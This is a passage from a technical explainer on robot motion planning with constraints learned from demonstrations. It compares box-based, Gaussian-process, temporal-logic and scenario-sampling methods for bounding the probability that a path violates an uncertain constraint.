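Simple geometry gives the answer in this example, but with seven or thirty unknown edges the satisfied region has no such simple formula. The planner of Chou, Ozay and Berenson instead fills the region with boxes. It chooses the path and the boxes together so that the path satisfies every hypothesis in every box, each box lies inside the consistent set, no two boxes overlap, and their total volume is at least $1-\delta$ times the volume of the consistent set. The total can be calculated directly because a box's volume is the product of its side lengths. In the example, checking the path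 against the largest obstacle in a box is enough to check it against every hypothesis in that box.

Boxes can't completely fill the satisfied region because it has a sloping edge. The region covers 87.5% of the square, but a single box covers at most 56.25%, two boxes 75% and three boxes 81.25%. Adding boxes brings the total closer to 87.5% but makes the planning problem slower to solve.

Their Theorem 3, which follows from this construction, states that any plan the method returns meets the original chance constraint but may be suboptimal. The boxes contain only hypotheses that the path satisfies, and they don't overlap, so the planner counts no hypothesis twice and its total can't exceed the true safety probability. The hypotheses between the boxes and the edge of the region count as violations although the path satisfies them, so the planner may reject an acceptable path.

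With a risk level of 20% and two boxes, for instance, the planner rejects the robot's line across the corner because it can confirm only a 75% probability of safety. The closest parallel line it accepts is the one where the distances add up to 1.55 metres. An exact calculation would have allowed a total as low as 1.37 metres.

The theorem applies to the planning problem as stated, which can be slow to solve. Chou, Ozay and Berenson describe shortcuts, one of which replaces the sum of volumes with a linear approximation. The resulting plan may not meet the required probability, so it has to be checked. In practice, when looking for the safest plan, they add boxes one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed. This preserves the lower bound but can produce a worse plan than choosing all the boxes together.

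The volume ratio also depends on the uniform prior. An alternative prior in the paper makes larger obstacles more probable, in proportion to the product of their side lengths, and produces more cautious paths. In the corner example, such a prior raises the violation probability of the same line from 12.5% to 34.4%.

### The quadrotor test

The main test of the box method uses a simulated quadrotor that carries a payload of unknown weight past an unknown obstacle. The hypothesis has seven parameters, six for the faces of a box-shaped obstacle and one for the limit on control effort, which stands in for the payload's weight. After one demonstration, the obstacle's extent in one direction and the exact control limit are still uncertain. The quadrotor has 30 time steps to reach its goal, too few for any path that satisfies every remaining hypothesis.

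No fully safe plan is available, so the planner searches for the path with the highest safety probability instead of one that meets a preset risk level. The first plan flies over every possible position of the obstacle, but the climb would violate some of the possible control limits. Its boxes cover 69.10% of the hypotheses, so its violation probability could be as high as 31%. A designer who allowed a risk of at most 5% would have to reject it.

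If a sensor detects a violation, the quadrotor updates its posterior and switches to a new plan. The share of the remaining hypotheses that each plan covers gives a prediction of how often the quadrotor will commit each number of violations:

| Violations so far | Share of remaining hypotheses covered by the next plan | Predicted probability of exactly this many violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.10% | 69.1% |
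| 1 | 54.90% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 56.33% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 73.91% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 98.00% | 1.6% |

Chou, Ozay and Berenson compared these predictions with 500,000 simulated trials and found a close match. The predictions imply an average of about 0.53 violations with a standard deviation of 0.93. In their comparison of planners, the method averaged 0.54 violations with a standard deviation of 0.94.

The two other planners in that comparison did worse. One drew possible constraints at random from the posterior and obeyed all of them, adding more until no path was left. It averaged 1.30 violations. The other, an optimistic planner, avoided only the places that every hypothesis forbids and replanned after each violation. It averaged 9.10 violations. The box method did better than random sampling because it could choose which hypotheses to satisfy, rather than having to satisfy every one drawn.

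However, each trial drew its true constraint at random from the consistent set, which is the planner's posterior. The match therefore shows that the program measured the volumes and updated the posterior correctly. It also suggests that the boxes missed few of the hypotheses that the plans satisfied. It gives no evidence that the posterior describes real obstacles and payloads. If real payloads were usually heavier than the posterior implies, the simulated violation counts would be the same, but a real quadrotor would break its control limit more often.

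In a second test, a planner did better by not having to satisfy every hypothesis. A quadrotor flies through a maze with five partly known obstacles, described by 30 parameters, and can detect obstacles up to two metres away. The method balances control effort against safety, with extra rules that let the quadrotor stop before hitting anything. Its average cost was 1.28, against 6.29 for a planner that satisfied every hypothesis and 5.51 for an optimistic planner that often flew into a dead end. The test environments also came from the planner's posterior.

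### Constraints without a fixed shape

Boxes fit shelves and walls better than trees. Each box used to describe an obstacle adds binary variables, and inference becomes exponentially harder as the number of boxes grows. Chou, Wang and Berenson assume no shape and instead treat the constraint as an unknown function $g$, which is zero or negative at permitted states and positive at forbidden ones. Their posterior over $g$ is a Gaussian process, and the whole function serves as $\theta$.

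The KKT conditions are used to find points on the unknown constraint's boundary, which serve as the data. At each time step of each demonstration, the program sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and tries to satisfy the conditions using only the cost and the known constraints. If it can't, the unknown constraint must be affecting the path, so the path is at the boundary and $g = 0$ there. This test can miss boundary points where the constraint doesn't affect the path. For example, a straight path along a flat wall may be optimal even without the wall.

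The direction of the push then gives the direction of the boundary. Sometimes several directions satisfy the conditions, often because the robot was also braking or turning. The method leaves those points out because a normal distribution can't represent this ambiguity well. It fits the Gaussian process to the remaining zeros and directions, with a penalty that keeps the demonstrated states on the permitted side.

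The advantage is clearest for a tree-shaped obstacle made of three ellipsoids. The Gaussian process's average prediction wrongly marked 0.6% of states as safe, compared with 14.9% for an earlier method that used six boxes and ran for two hours. For an obstacle made of two boxes, the earlier method recovered the constraint exactly when given that structure, while the Gaussian process wrongly marked 3.2% of states as safe and 1.6% as unsafe.

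### A normal distribution along the path

For any single state, the Gaussian process gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the value of $g$. The state is safe with probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A mean 1.645 standard deviations below zero gives a probability of 0.95.

For a path of $K$ states, the values of $g$ follow a $K$-variate normal distribution. It has a list of $K$ means, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how strongly the values at different states vary together. The path is safe if all $K$ values are at or below zero:

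$$1 - p(\tau) = P\big(g(s_1) \le 0, \dots, g(s_K) \le 0 \mid D\big) = \int_{-\infty}^{0} \!\!\cdots \int_{-\infty}^{0} \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{z};\, \boldsymbol{\mu}, \Sigma)\, d\mathbf{z}$$

This is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution at the point where all coordinates are zero.

Suppose a path has only two states, each safe with probability 0.95. If the two values of $g$ are uncorrelated, the path is safe with probability $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. If their correlation is 1, the states are always safe or unsafe together, so the probability is 0.95. Most of the increase comes above a correlation of 0.5, where the probability is still only about 0.912. At 0.9 it is about 0.932. If the correlation is $-1$, the states are never unsafe together, and the probability falls to 0.90, the lowest value that Boole's inequality allows.

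The correlations come from the Gaussian process's kernel, a formula for how closely the values of $g$ at two places are related. In this paper, the kernel's correlation depends on the distance between the places. Before any data, it is 0.88 at half the kernel's length scale, 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three. The demonstrations then change these values. Closely spaced states therefore tend to be safe or unsafe together, while distant states are more nearly independent.

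The planner uses this probability to decide which states to add to a rapidly exploring random tree, a search method that grows a tree of reachable states from the start. In each round, it picks a random target, finds the nearest state in the tree and steers the robot from there towards the target to produce a candidate state. It computes the safety probability of the entire path from the start to the candidate, and adds the candidate only if that probability is at least $1-\delta$. The planner stops when a state is close enough to the goal.

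Adding a state to a path can never lower its violation probability, so once a path fails the test, every extension of it would fail too and the planner can discard it. The candidate state may still be reachable by a safer route, which a later round can find. The search returns the first acceptable path it completes, which may not be the shortest.

### The cost of a safety margin

In one of their tests, a simulated car must stay below a maximum elevation on hilly ground. The learner has no map of the hills, only nine demonstrations that took the shortest permitted routes. To see how accurate the learned constraint was, Chou, Wang and Berenson marked a state as safe only if the mean of $g$ was at least a chosen number of standard deviations below zero:

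| Margin in standard deviations | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.741% | 0.424% |
| 1 | 0.319% | 58.761% |
| 2 | 0.071% | 64.807% |
| 2.33 | 0.042% | 66.305% |

Widening the margin to 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to a per-state safety probability of 99%, cut the dangerous errors by a factor of about 40. It also made the method reject about two thirds of the states by mistake. Most of these mistaken rejections already appeared at a margin of one standard deviation. The car learned the constraint near the demonstrated routes, and elsewhere the Gaussian process stayed so uncertain that even a small margin excluded most of the map.

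The planner tests whole paths instead of using these margins, but it has the same problem. A path is never safer than its least safe state, so for a path to be safe with probability 0.9, the level in this test, every state on it must be safe with probability at least 0.9. That requires a margin of 1.28 standard deviations, which according to the table wrongly excludes between 59% and 65% of states. The planner therefore keeps the car close to the demonstrated routes. Chou, Wang and Berenson think this caution may be desirable, because the map may contain hazards that no demonstration touched, but they also list it as a limitation because it can restrict the robot needlessly.

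All five plans shown for the car satisfied the true constraint. This is weak evidence about whether 0.9 is the right number, because if each plan had an independent 10% risk of violating the constraint, all five would still succeed 59% of the time. The plans also face the same hills, so they amount to fewer than five independent trials. Planning took three minutes on average, half of it spent computing cumulative normal probabilities.

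### What "exact" means

Chou, Ozay and Berenson call the safety guarantees of their box planner exact, and Chou, Wang and Berenson say their planner evaluates the path probability exactly. In both cases, "exact" means that the calculation includes the dependence between states instead of assuming independence or using Boole's inequality. The computed probability can still have error.

The integral of a $K$-variate normal distribution generally has no closed form, so the planner uses a numerical routine, which introduces some error. The box method's arithmetic is exact under a uniform prior, but its result is only a lower bound on the safety probability.

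Checking only some of the points on a path can cause a larger error. In the corner example, suppose the program checks the robot's path at only three points, whose distances from the two walls are 1 and 0.5 metres, 0.75 and 0.75, and 0.5 and 1. An obstacle is at most 1 metre long in each direction, so it can reach past the middle point but not past the other two. The program finds a violation only if both $r$ and $t$ exceed 0.75, and the probability of this is 6.25%. The true violation probability is twice that, because the robot can also hit the obstacle between the checked points. Closer spacing reduces the error but makes the covariance matrix larger and the integral slower to compute.

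*Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) covers the time between checks in a related problem, where the safety limits are known and the robot's state is uncertain. It proves a sufficient condition for a chance constraint to hold throughout a segment of the path, but the constraint limits the risk at each moment rather than over the whole segment.

Both methods also assume that the robot follows the planned path. In the first quadrotor test, the planner used a simplified model of the quadrotor's motion, so the 69.10% applies to the planned path and not necessarily to the one flown. Learning the dynamics from data makes the calculation harder. According to *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review of controllers that do this, the constraint sets needed for a chance constraint that covers all time steps together can be difficult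 to compute directly.

The form of the posterior, whether boxes or a Gaussian process, limits how accurate the probability can be. In a test by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, a robot arm's program assumed one box-shaped shelf, so its posterior gave no weight to two boxes. The arm then bumped into a second object. No single box could fit both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program switched to two boxes.

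With a Gaussian process, the difficulty is the size of the gradients. The KKT conditions determine the direction in which $g$ rises at the boundary but not how steeply, so the method sets the steepness by convention. If every gradient were wrong by the same factor, the fitted means and standard deviations would scale together, and the probabilities would hardly change. But the factor can differ between boundary points, in which case the fitted constraint can have the right boundary at the data but still give the wrong probability for a nearby path.

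### Later versions

Recent papers build on the same KKT evidence, but several of them no longer compute the probability of a whole path. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, from December 2025, keeps the Gaussian process and uses its uncertainty to request better demonstrations. The method finds the points on the likely boundary where the uncertainty is greatest, then places a start and a goal so that the demonstrator's best route between them will touch the boundary there. For a simulated quadcopter, the resulting constraint classified 99.2% of sampled states correctly, against 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. More data of this kind could reduce the large areas that a safety margin wrongly excludes. The paper's probability test applies only to single states and is used to place the starts and goals, with thresholds as low as 0.3.

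Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, learn constraints from video by tracking a few points on each object. They recover a single value for each limit, such as the clearance between a rope and an obstacle, and add margins for errors in perception and in the learned dynamics. In an example with position errors of up to 5 millimetres, the margin raises the required clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres, though some of the constants used to calculate it are illustrative because the true values are unknown. Such a margin protects against every error up to a certain size without assigning probabilities to the errors, so it can't be compared directly with a risk level. In 100 simulated trials with the rope, 92% of the plans avoided the obstacle.

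Zhang and colleagues object that Gaussian process methods scale poorly with dataset size and require known dynamics. They learn the dynamics from the demonstrations and represent the constraint with a neural network, which can handle more complicated robots. The network gives only a single estimate of the constraint, so a planner using it has no posterior for calculating $p(\tau)$.

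## Finite sets of hypotheses and sampled constraints

The box and Gaussian-process methods restrict the posterior to a convenient form. A program doesn't need this restriction if there are few enough hypotheses to list, or if it can sample hypotheses from the posterior and check the path against them.

### The weight of the satisfied hypotheses

Let $w_i = P(\theta_i \mid D)$ be the weight of hypothesis $i$, and let $z_i(\tau)$ be one if the path $\tau$ satisfies it and zero otherwise. The chance constraint then requires the satisfied hypotheses to have a total weight of at least $1-\delta$:

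$$\sum_i w_i\, z_i(\tau) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

Obeying a fixed set of hypotheses with a total weight of at least $1-\delta$ is sufficient to meet the chance constraint, but not necessary. Suppose hypotheses A, B and C have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\delta$ is 0.3. A and B have a total weight of 0.8, and A and C have 0.7, so a path that satisfies either pair is acceptable. If no path satisfies both A and B, a planner required to satisfy that pair will find nothing, even if a path satisfies both A and C.

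An acceptable path can violate the most probable hypothesis. If four hypotheses have weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, a path that violates only the first still satisfies hypotheses with a total weight of 0.72.

A planner can avoid committing too early by treating each $z_i$ as a yes-or-no variable and searching for the path and the variables together. This finds every acceptable combination, but $n$ hypotheses allow up to $2^n$ combinations, so the search can be slow.

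### Four ways to satisfy a belief

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) studies robots whose hypotheses are formulas in linear temporal logic. These formulas describe the order and timing of events with terms like "never", "eventually" and "until", as in "don't place the bowl until the plate is on the table". A formula can also include a goal, so failing to finish the task counts as a violation.

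They propose four criteria for satisfying a posterior over formulas, each expressed as a reward for the robot:

- "Most likely" rewards the robot for satisfying the most probable formula and ignores the others.
- "Maximum coverage" adds one point for each satisfied formula and subtracts one for each violated formula, whatever their probabilities.
- "Minimum regret" does the same but multiplies each point by the formula's probability.
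- "Chance constrained" keeps the most probable formulas until their total weight reaches $1-\delta$, drops the rest, and applies the weighted sum to those it kept.

The minimum-regret reward equals the weight of the satisfied formulas minus the weight of the violated ones, which is $1-2p(\tau)$, so maximising it minimises the violation probability $p(\tau)$. If any path meets a given chance constraint, the path with the highest minimum-regret reward meets it too.

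The "chance constrained" criterion doesn't have this property. In the example with A, B and C, it keeps A and B, and a path that satisfies both earns 0.8. If no such path exists, a path that satisfies A and C and a path that satisfies only A both earn $0.5-0.3=0.2$, because the reward no longer includes C. Their violation probabilities are 30% and 50%, and only the 30% path is acceptable.

There may also be no acceptable path. In one of the paper's examples, three formulas have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and satisfying the most probable one rules out satisfying either of the others. With $\delta = 0.1$, the criterion keeps the formulas with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15. The robot's best option is to satisfy the 0.8 formula, which leaves a violation probability of 20%, twice the permitted level. A planner with a real chance constraint would report that no plan is acceptable. Maximising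 the reward instead produces the 20% plan without a warning, although a designer could notice that its reward is 0.65 rather than the full 0.95.

Shah, Li and Shah suggest this criterion mainly as a way to save computation when many formulas have low probabilities. They consider minimum regret the natural choice for formulas inferred from demonstrations.

### Setting a dinner table

They tested the criteria on a robot arm that had to put eight objects on a dinner table. The large plate, small plate and bowl formed a stack, so the robot had to place them in that order. The posterior inferred from 30 demonstrations contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. For each criterion, they trained a policy in simulation, where each placement succeeded 80% of the time, then ran it 20 times on the real robot and 20,000 times in simulation.

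| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the policy trained on it violated the true specification in about half the simulated runs, the rate one would expect if the robot placed two of the objects in random order.

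With $\delta = 0.3$, the criterion dropped the true formula, yet the robot almost never violated it. Together, the three remaining formulas probably contained all the necessary ordering rules. The experiment therefore supports planning with several formulas instead of one. It doesn't test whether the 10% and 30% risk levels were accurate, because there was only one true formula, and if the robot had missed one of its ordering rules, it would have risked breaking that rule in every run.

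Using more formulas also made the robot less flexible. The minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, warn that trying to satisfy many candidate formulas can restrict a task too much. Their robot performs the task in the way whose acceptability is most uncertain, then asks the teacher whether it was acceptable. They update the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of random samples.

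### Testing a fixed path on samples

Suppose a program draws $N$ independent hypotheses from the posterior. A path chosen beforehand, with violation probability $p$, satisfies all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is greater than some level $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no violation is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep that chance at or below $\beta$, the program needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

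For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 134.7, so if the path satisfies 135 sampled hypotheses, the designer can state with 99.9% confidence that its violation probability is at most 5%. *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relation in the form $p \le 1-\beta^{1/N}$. Its samples represent unknown dynamics and noise instead of unknown constraints, but the argument is identical.

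The test is strict, because a path with a violation probability of only 1% would fail it about three times in four. A designer who decides in advance to tolerate one violation needs 181 samples for the same guarantee.

### Choosing the path with the same samples

The calculation fails if the planner uses the samples to choose the path. Suppose a cleaning robot has to sweep as many of 10,000 tiles as possible without touching the one cracked tile, and each tile is equally likely to be cracked. The planner samples 135 possible positions for the cracked tile and sweeps all the tiles that were not drawn. This plan violates none of the 135 sampled hypotheses, but the probability that it touches the cracked tile is at least 98.65%.

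The problem is manageable if the planner chooses from a finite list drawn up before sampling. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any unsafe path on the list passes the test is at most the sum of the individual chances. For a million candidate paths, 405 samples are enough to keep that sum to 0.1%. This argument doesn't apply directly to paths with continuously adjustable waypoints, because there are infinitely many of them.

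*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced what became known as the scenario approach to such problems. The planner draws $N$ hypotheses, called scenarios, and finds the best plan that satisfies all of them. The theory applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, and the objective the planner minimizes is never higher for the mixture than the corresponding average of its values for the two plans.

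If the problem is convex and a plan consists of $d$ adjustable numbers, at most $d$ of the sampled constraints are "support constraints", meaning that removing any one of them would change the solution. In two dimensions, for example, the best point often lies in a corner where two constraint lines meet, and the other lines have no effect on it. The remaining samples therefore work much like a test set, although the proof has to account for not knowing beforehand which samples will be the support constraints.

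Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the probability of obtaining a plan whose violation probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

This is the probability of fewer than $d$ successes in $N$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. No smaller bound works for all convex problems, because some reach it exactly. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler sufficient condition:

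$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

A plan with five adjustable waypoints on a flat floor has $d = 10$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the condition requires 677 samples. Solving the binomial formula numerically gives 447, compared with 135 for a path fixed in advance.

### What the confidence level means

The 5% bounds the posterior probability that the plan violates the true constraint, while the 99.9% concerns the random sampling of hypotheses. The computer might draw hypotheses that represent the posterior badly, or even draw the same one 677 times. $\beta$ limits the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the 5% bound fails.

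This adds a layer of probability that the original chance constraint didn't contain. A designer can remove it by averaging over the possible samples. In the worst case, an unlucky sample leads to a plan that certainly violates the constraint, so the overall violation probability is at most $\varepsilon + \beta$, or 5.1%. To keep this bound at 5%, the designer could set $\varepsilon$ to 4.9%.

The required number of samples grows slowly as $\beta$ shrinks because $\beta$ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing $\beta$ from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises the requirement from 677 samples to 1,322. But additional samples only describe the same posterior more accurately. They provide no new evidence about the true constraint and can't correct a posterior that rests on a bad model of the demonstrator.

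### Testing the finished plan on fresh samples

Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) emphasise in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* that the scenario approach uses the same data to design a plan and to certify it. This is valuable when each sample is an expensive measurement. Drawing samples from a posterior takes only computing time, so a designer can also make the plan with one set and test it on another. Because the plan is fixed before the second set is drawn, the simple formula applies and 135 fresh samples are enough, whether or not the problem is convex.

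In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) follow this procedure for a simulated system with unknown dynamics. They use 696 posterior samples to find a candidate for a region that the system never leaves once inside, and 232 new samples to test it. They chose 232 to certify a 5% bound at 99.9% confidence, using a general theorem that requires more samples than the direct calculation.

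In 50 repetitions, 36 candidates passed the test and 14 failed. All 36 were valid for the true system. This is encouraging but not strong evidence for the 5% figure, since 36 candidates that each had an independent 5% risk of being invalid would all be valid 16% of the time. The 14 that failed may also have had violation probabilities below 5%, since a candidate with a violation probability of 0.14% would fail at least one of 232 tests about 28% of the time.

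If a candidate fails, the designer can test another on new samples. But each attempt gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass, so the confidence falls with the number of attempts. After ten attempts at $\beta = 0.001$, the probability that an unsafe candidate has passed could be as high as 1%.

### Obstacles make the problem non-convex

A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a path halfway between those two would hit the obstacle. The set of permitted paths is therefore not convex, and the number of support constraints can exceed $d$. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) gives an example in which removing any one of six constraints changes the solution. In the cleaning example, every tile in the sample changes the robot's plan.

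Their method calculates the bound after the planner has found a solution. A program looks for a subset of the samples that would have produced the same plan on its own, for instance by removing samples one at a time and planning again. A smaller subset gives a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 samples and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, a subset of six gives a bound of 5.4%, and a subset of eleven gives 7.7%. A sharper formula lowers the bound for six to about 3.1%. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) extended this formula to non-convex problems.

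The designer can't tell in advance how many samples a given risk level will require, because additional samples may enlarge the subset. Finding the subset can also be slow. Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues planned control inputs for a simulated nonlinear system with 200 samples per run. The average bound on the risk was 11.0% at 99% confidence, and the plan violated the constraints in 4 of the 81 runs that produced a plan. Computing a plan took about six minutes on average, but computing its guarantee took more than four hours. Generating the 200 samples had taken 15 minutes, so testing the plan on fresh samples would have been much faster.

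Some non-convex problems still allow a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose a problem becomes convex once the planner has chosen which side to pass each of five obstacles on, which gives 32 combinations. Dividing $\beta$ by 32 covers all of them by Boole's inequality, and raises the requirement in the earlier example only from 677 samples to 815.

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) describes another exception, in which only the numerical limits are uncertain. Suppose a robot must obey unknown limits on its speed, noise and force. For each limit, only the strictest sampled value affects the plan, so at most three samples matter, however complicated the rest of the planning problem is. The simple formula with $d = 3$ then requires 397 samples for the same 5% violation probability and 99.9%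 confidence. The result also covers suboptimal plans, which is useful because planners often can't find the best solution to a non-convex problem. It doesn't generally cover obstacles of unknown shape.

### Correlated samples

All these sample sizes are for independent draws from the posterior. MCMC algorithms usually change the current hypothesis a little at a time, so successive samples tend to be similar. *A Review of Multiple Try MCMC algorithms for Signal Processing* (2018) notes that more samples are therefore needed for the same accuracy.

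The effect on a safety test can be large. Suppose each draw repeats the previous hypothesis with probability 90% and otherwise picks a new one independently from the posterior. A path with a 5% violation probability would then pass 135 tests in a row with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.995^{134} \approx 0.49$$

With independent draws, it would pass with a probability of about 0.1%.

The usual remedy is thinning, which means keeping only widely spaced samples. Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues measured how quickly the correlation decayed and chose to discard 150 draws between each pair they kept, so their 928 samples required about 140,000 draws. The remaining samples are only approximately independent, so the 99.9% is also approximate.

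Thinning doesn't help if the algorithm has missed part of the posterior. According to *Post-Processing of MCMC* (2021), thinned samples remain biased if the chain has not converged. Suppose the posterior gives 90% to a shelf on the left and 10% to a shelf on the right, and the algorithm never reaches the hypotheses on the right. A path through the right shelf would pass every test despite its 10% violation probability. Low correlation between the samples would not rule out this problem. Designers discard the initial draws to let the algorithm settle, but Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee for how many must be discarded.

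### Small risk levels and unused risk

The required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. For a fixed path at 99.9% confidence, lowering the bound from 5% to 0.1% raises it from 135 to 6,905. For convex planning with $d = 10$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, Campi and Garatti calculate 581 samples at 5% and 29,513 at 0.1%. The planner must satisfy all the sampled constraints at once. If the samples come from an MCMC algorithm with the thinning described above, obtaining 29,513 takes about 4.5 million draws.

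*Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) gives an even higher figure of more than 200,000 samples for a 0.1% risk level with $d = 15$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$. The formula of Campi, Garatti and Prandini reduces this to 53,026. The 2020 paper's method needs only about 2,000 because it exploits the structure of problems where rare, extreme values cause the violations. A general posterior over constraints may not have that structure.

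Satisfying every sample can also make a plan more cautious than the designer intended. In the convex problems that reach Campi and Garatti's bound exactly, the average violation probability is $d/(N+1)$. With 677 samples and $d = 10$, that is about 1.5%, less than a third of the permitted 5%. This caution can leave no feasible plan. In the quadrotor test of Chou, Ozay and Berenson, a planner that obeyed every sampled constraint produced more violations than one that could choose which hypotheses to satisfy.

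A planner can make the same kind of choice with $N$ samples by treating them as a finite set of hypotheses, each with weight $1/N$. With 1,000 samples, it might look for the best path that violates at most 30 of them. That path's true violation probability will probably be higher than 3%, because the planner chose the path to suit those samples. A test on fresh samples, with the number of tolerated violations fixed in advance, can then check whether the true probability is below 5%.

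## One guarantee from two kinds of uncertainty

For a robot that can slip, $V(\theta)$ is the probability, over the dynamics alone, that a policy $\pi$ violates the constraint at some time in the horizon if $\theta$ is the true hypothesis. The joint violation probability is its posterior average, by the law of total probability:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,P(\text{violation} \mid \theta, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,V(\theta) = J(\pi)$$

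The second equality assumes that, once $\theta$ is known, the demonstrations $D$ give no further information about where the robot will slip. If they do, perhaps because the demonstrators slipped too, then $\theta$ has to include the unknown slip probability as well as the constraint. The formulas stay the same, so results about unknown dynamics also apply to unknown constraints.

### Two ways to limit the risk

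The averaged guarantee limits the joint violation probability directly:

$$J(\pi) \le \delta$$

The two-level guarantee keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart:

$$P\big(V(\theta) \le \alpha \mid D\big) \ge 1-\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ limits the risk from the dynamics, and $\beta$ limits the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which the policy exceeds $\alpha$.

With deterministic dynamics, $V(\theta)$ is either 0 or 1, and its average is the per-trajectory violation probability $p(\tau)$. For any $\alpha$ below 1, $V(\theta) \le \alpha$ means $V(\theta) = 0$, so the two-level guarantee requires $p(\tau) \le \beta$. The two guarantees are then the same when $\beta = \delta$. If the constraint is known and only the motion is random, $V$ has a single value and both guarantees limit it directly. The guarantees differ only when both the constraint and the motion are uncertain.

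### Two routes past the carpet

The household robot's posterior still gives a probability of 0.05 that the carpet is forbidden. Route A runs beside the carpet for ten steps, and at each step the robot slips onto it with probability 0.02. $V$ is $1-0.98^{10}$, about 0.183, if the carpet is forbidden and zero if it is permitted. The average of $V$ over the posterior is $0.05 \times 0.183$, about 0.0091.

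Route B avoids the carpet but passes a painted line that the robot must not cross. The floor there is drier, and the robot slips over the line with probability 0.0091 during the whole run. This rule is known and holds whether or not the carpet is forbidden, so $V$ is 0.0091 under every hypothesis.

Both routes meet an averaged limit of 0.01. Only Route B keeps $V$ at or below 0.01 with posterior probability 0.99, because Route A's $V$ exceeds 0.01 with posterior probability 0.05.

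Repeating the trip 100 times, without learning anything about the carpet, separates the routes further:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ if the carpet is forbidden | 0.183 | 0.0091 |
| $V$ if the carpet is permitted | 0 | 0.0091 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| Posterior probability that $V \le 0.01$ | 0.95 | 1 |
| Probability of any violation in 100 runs | 0.05 | 0.60 |
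| Expected number of runs with a violation, out of 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On Route A, either about 18 of the 100 runs will contain a violation or none will. On Route B, the violations are independent, so the robot will probably have at most two.

### What each guarantee implies about the other

A small enough average implies a two-level guarantee. The hypotheses with $V(\theta) > \alpha$ contribute at least $\alpha$ times their total posterior probability to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. This gives Markov's inequality:

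$$P\big(V(\theta) > \alpha \mid D\big) \le \frac{J(\pi)}{\alpha}$$

If the average is at most $\alpha\beta$, the right-hand side is at most $\beta$, and the two-level guarantee holds.

In the other direction, suppose the two-level guarantee holds, and let $q \le \beta$ be the posterior probability that $V(\theta) > \alpha$. Those hypotheses have $V$ at most 1 and the others have $V$ at most $\alpha$, so

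$$J(\pi) \le (1-q)\,\alpha + q \le \alpha + \beta - \alpha\beta \le \alpha+\beta$$

Using the first link to establish $V \le 0.01$ with posterior probability 0.99 from the average alone requires an average of at most 0.0001. Route B's average is about 90 times that limit, although its $V$ is below 0.01 under every hypothesis. The second link is much less restrictive, because setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.005 each keeps the average below 0.01.

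Neither link can be much improved without knowing more about how $V$ varies. If $V$ is just above $\alpha$ for hypotheses with a total probability just above $\beta$, and zero elsewhere, the two-level guarantee fails even though the average barely exceeds $\alpha\beta$. If $V$ is 1 with probability $\beta$ and $\alpha$ otherwise, the two-level guarantee holds and the average is $\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta$.

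### The case for the average

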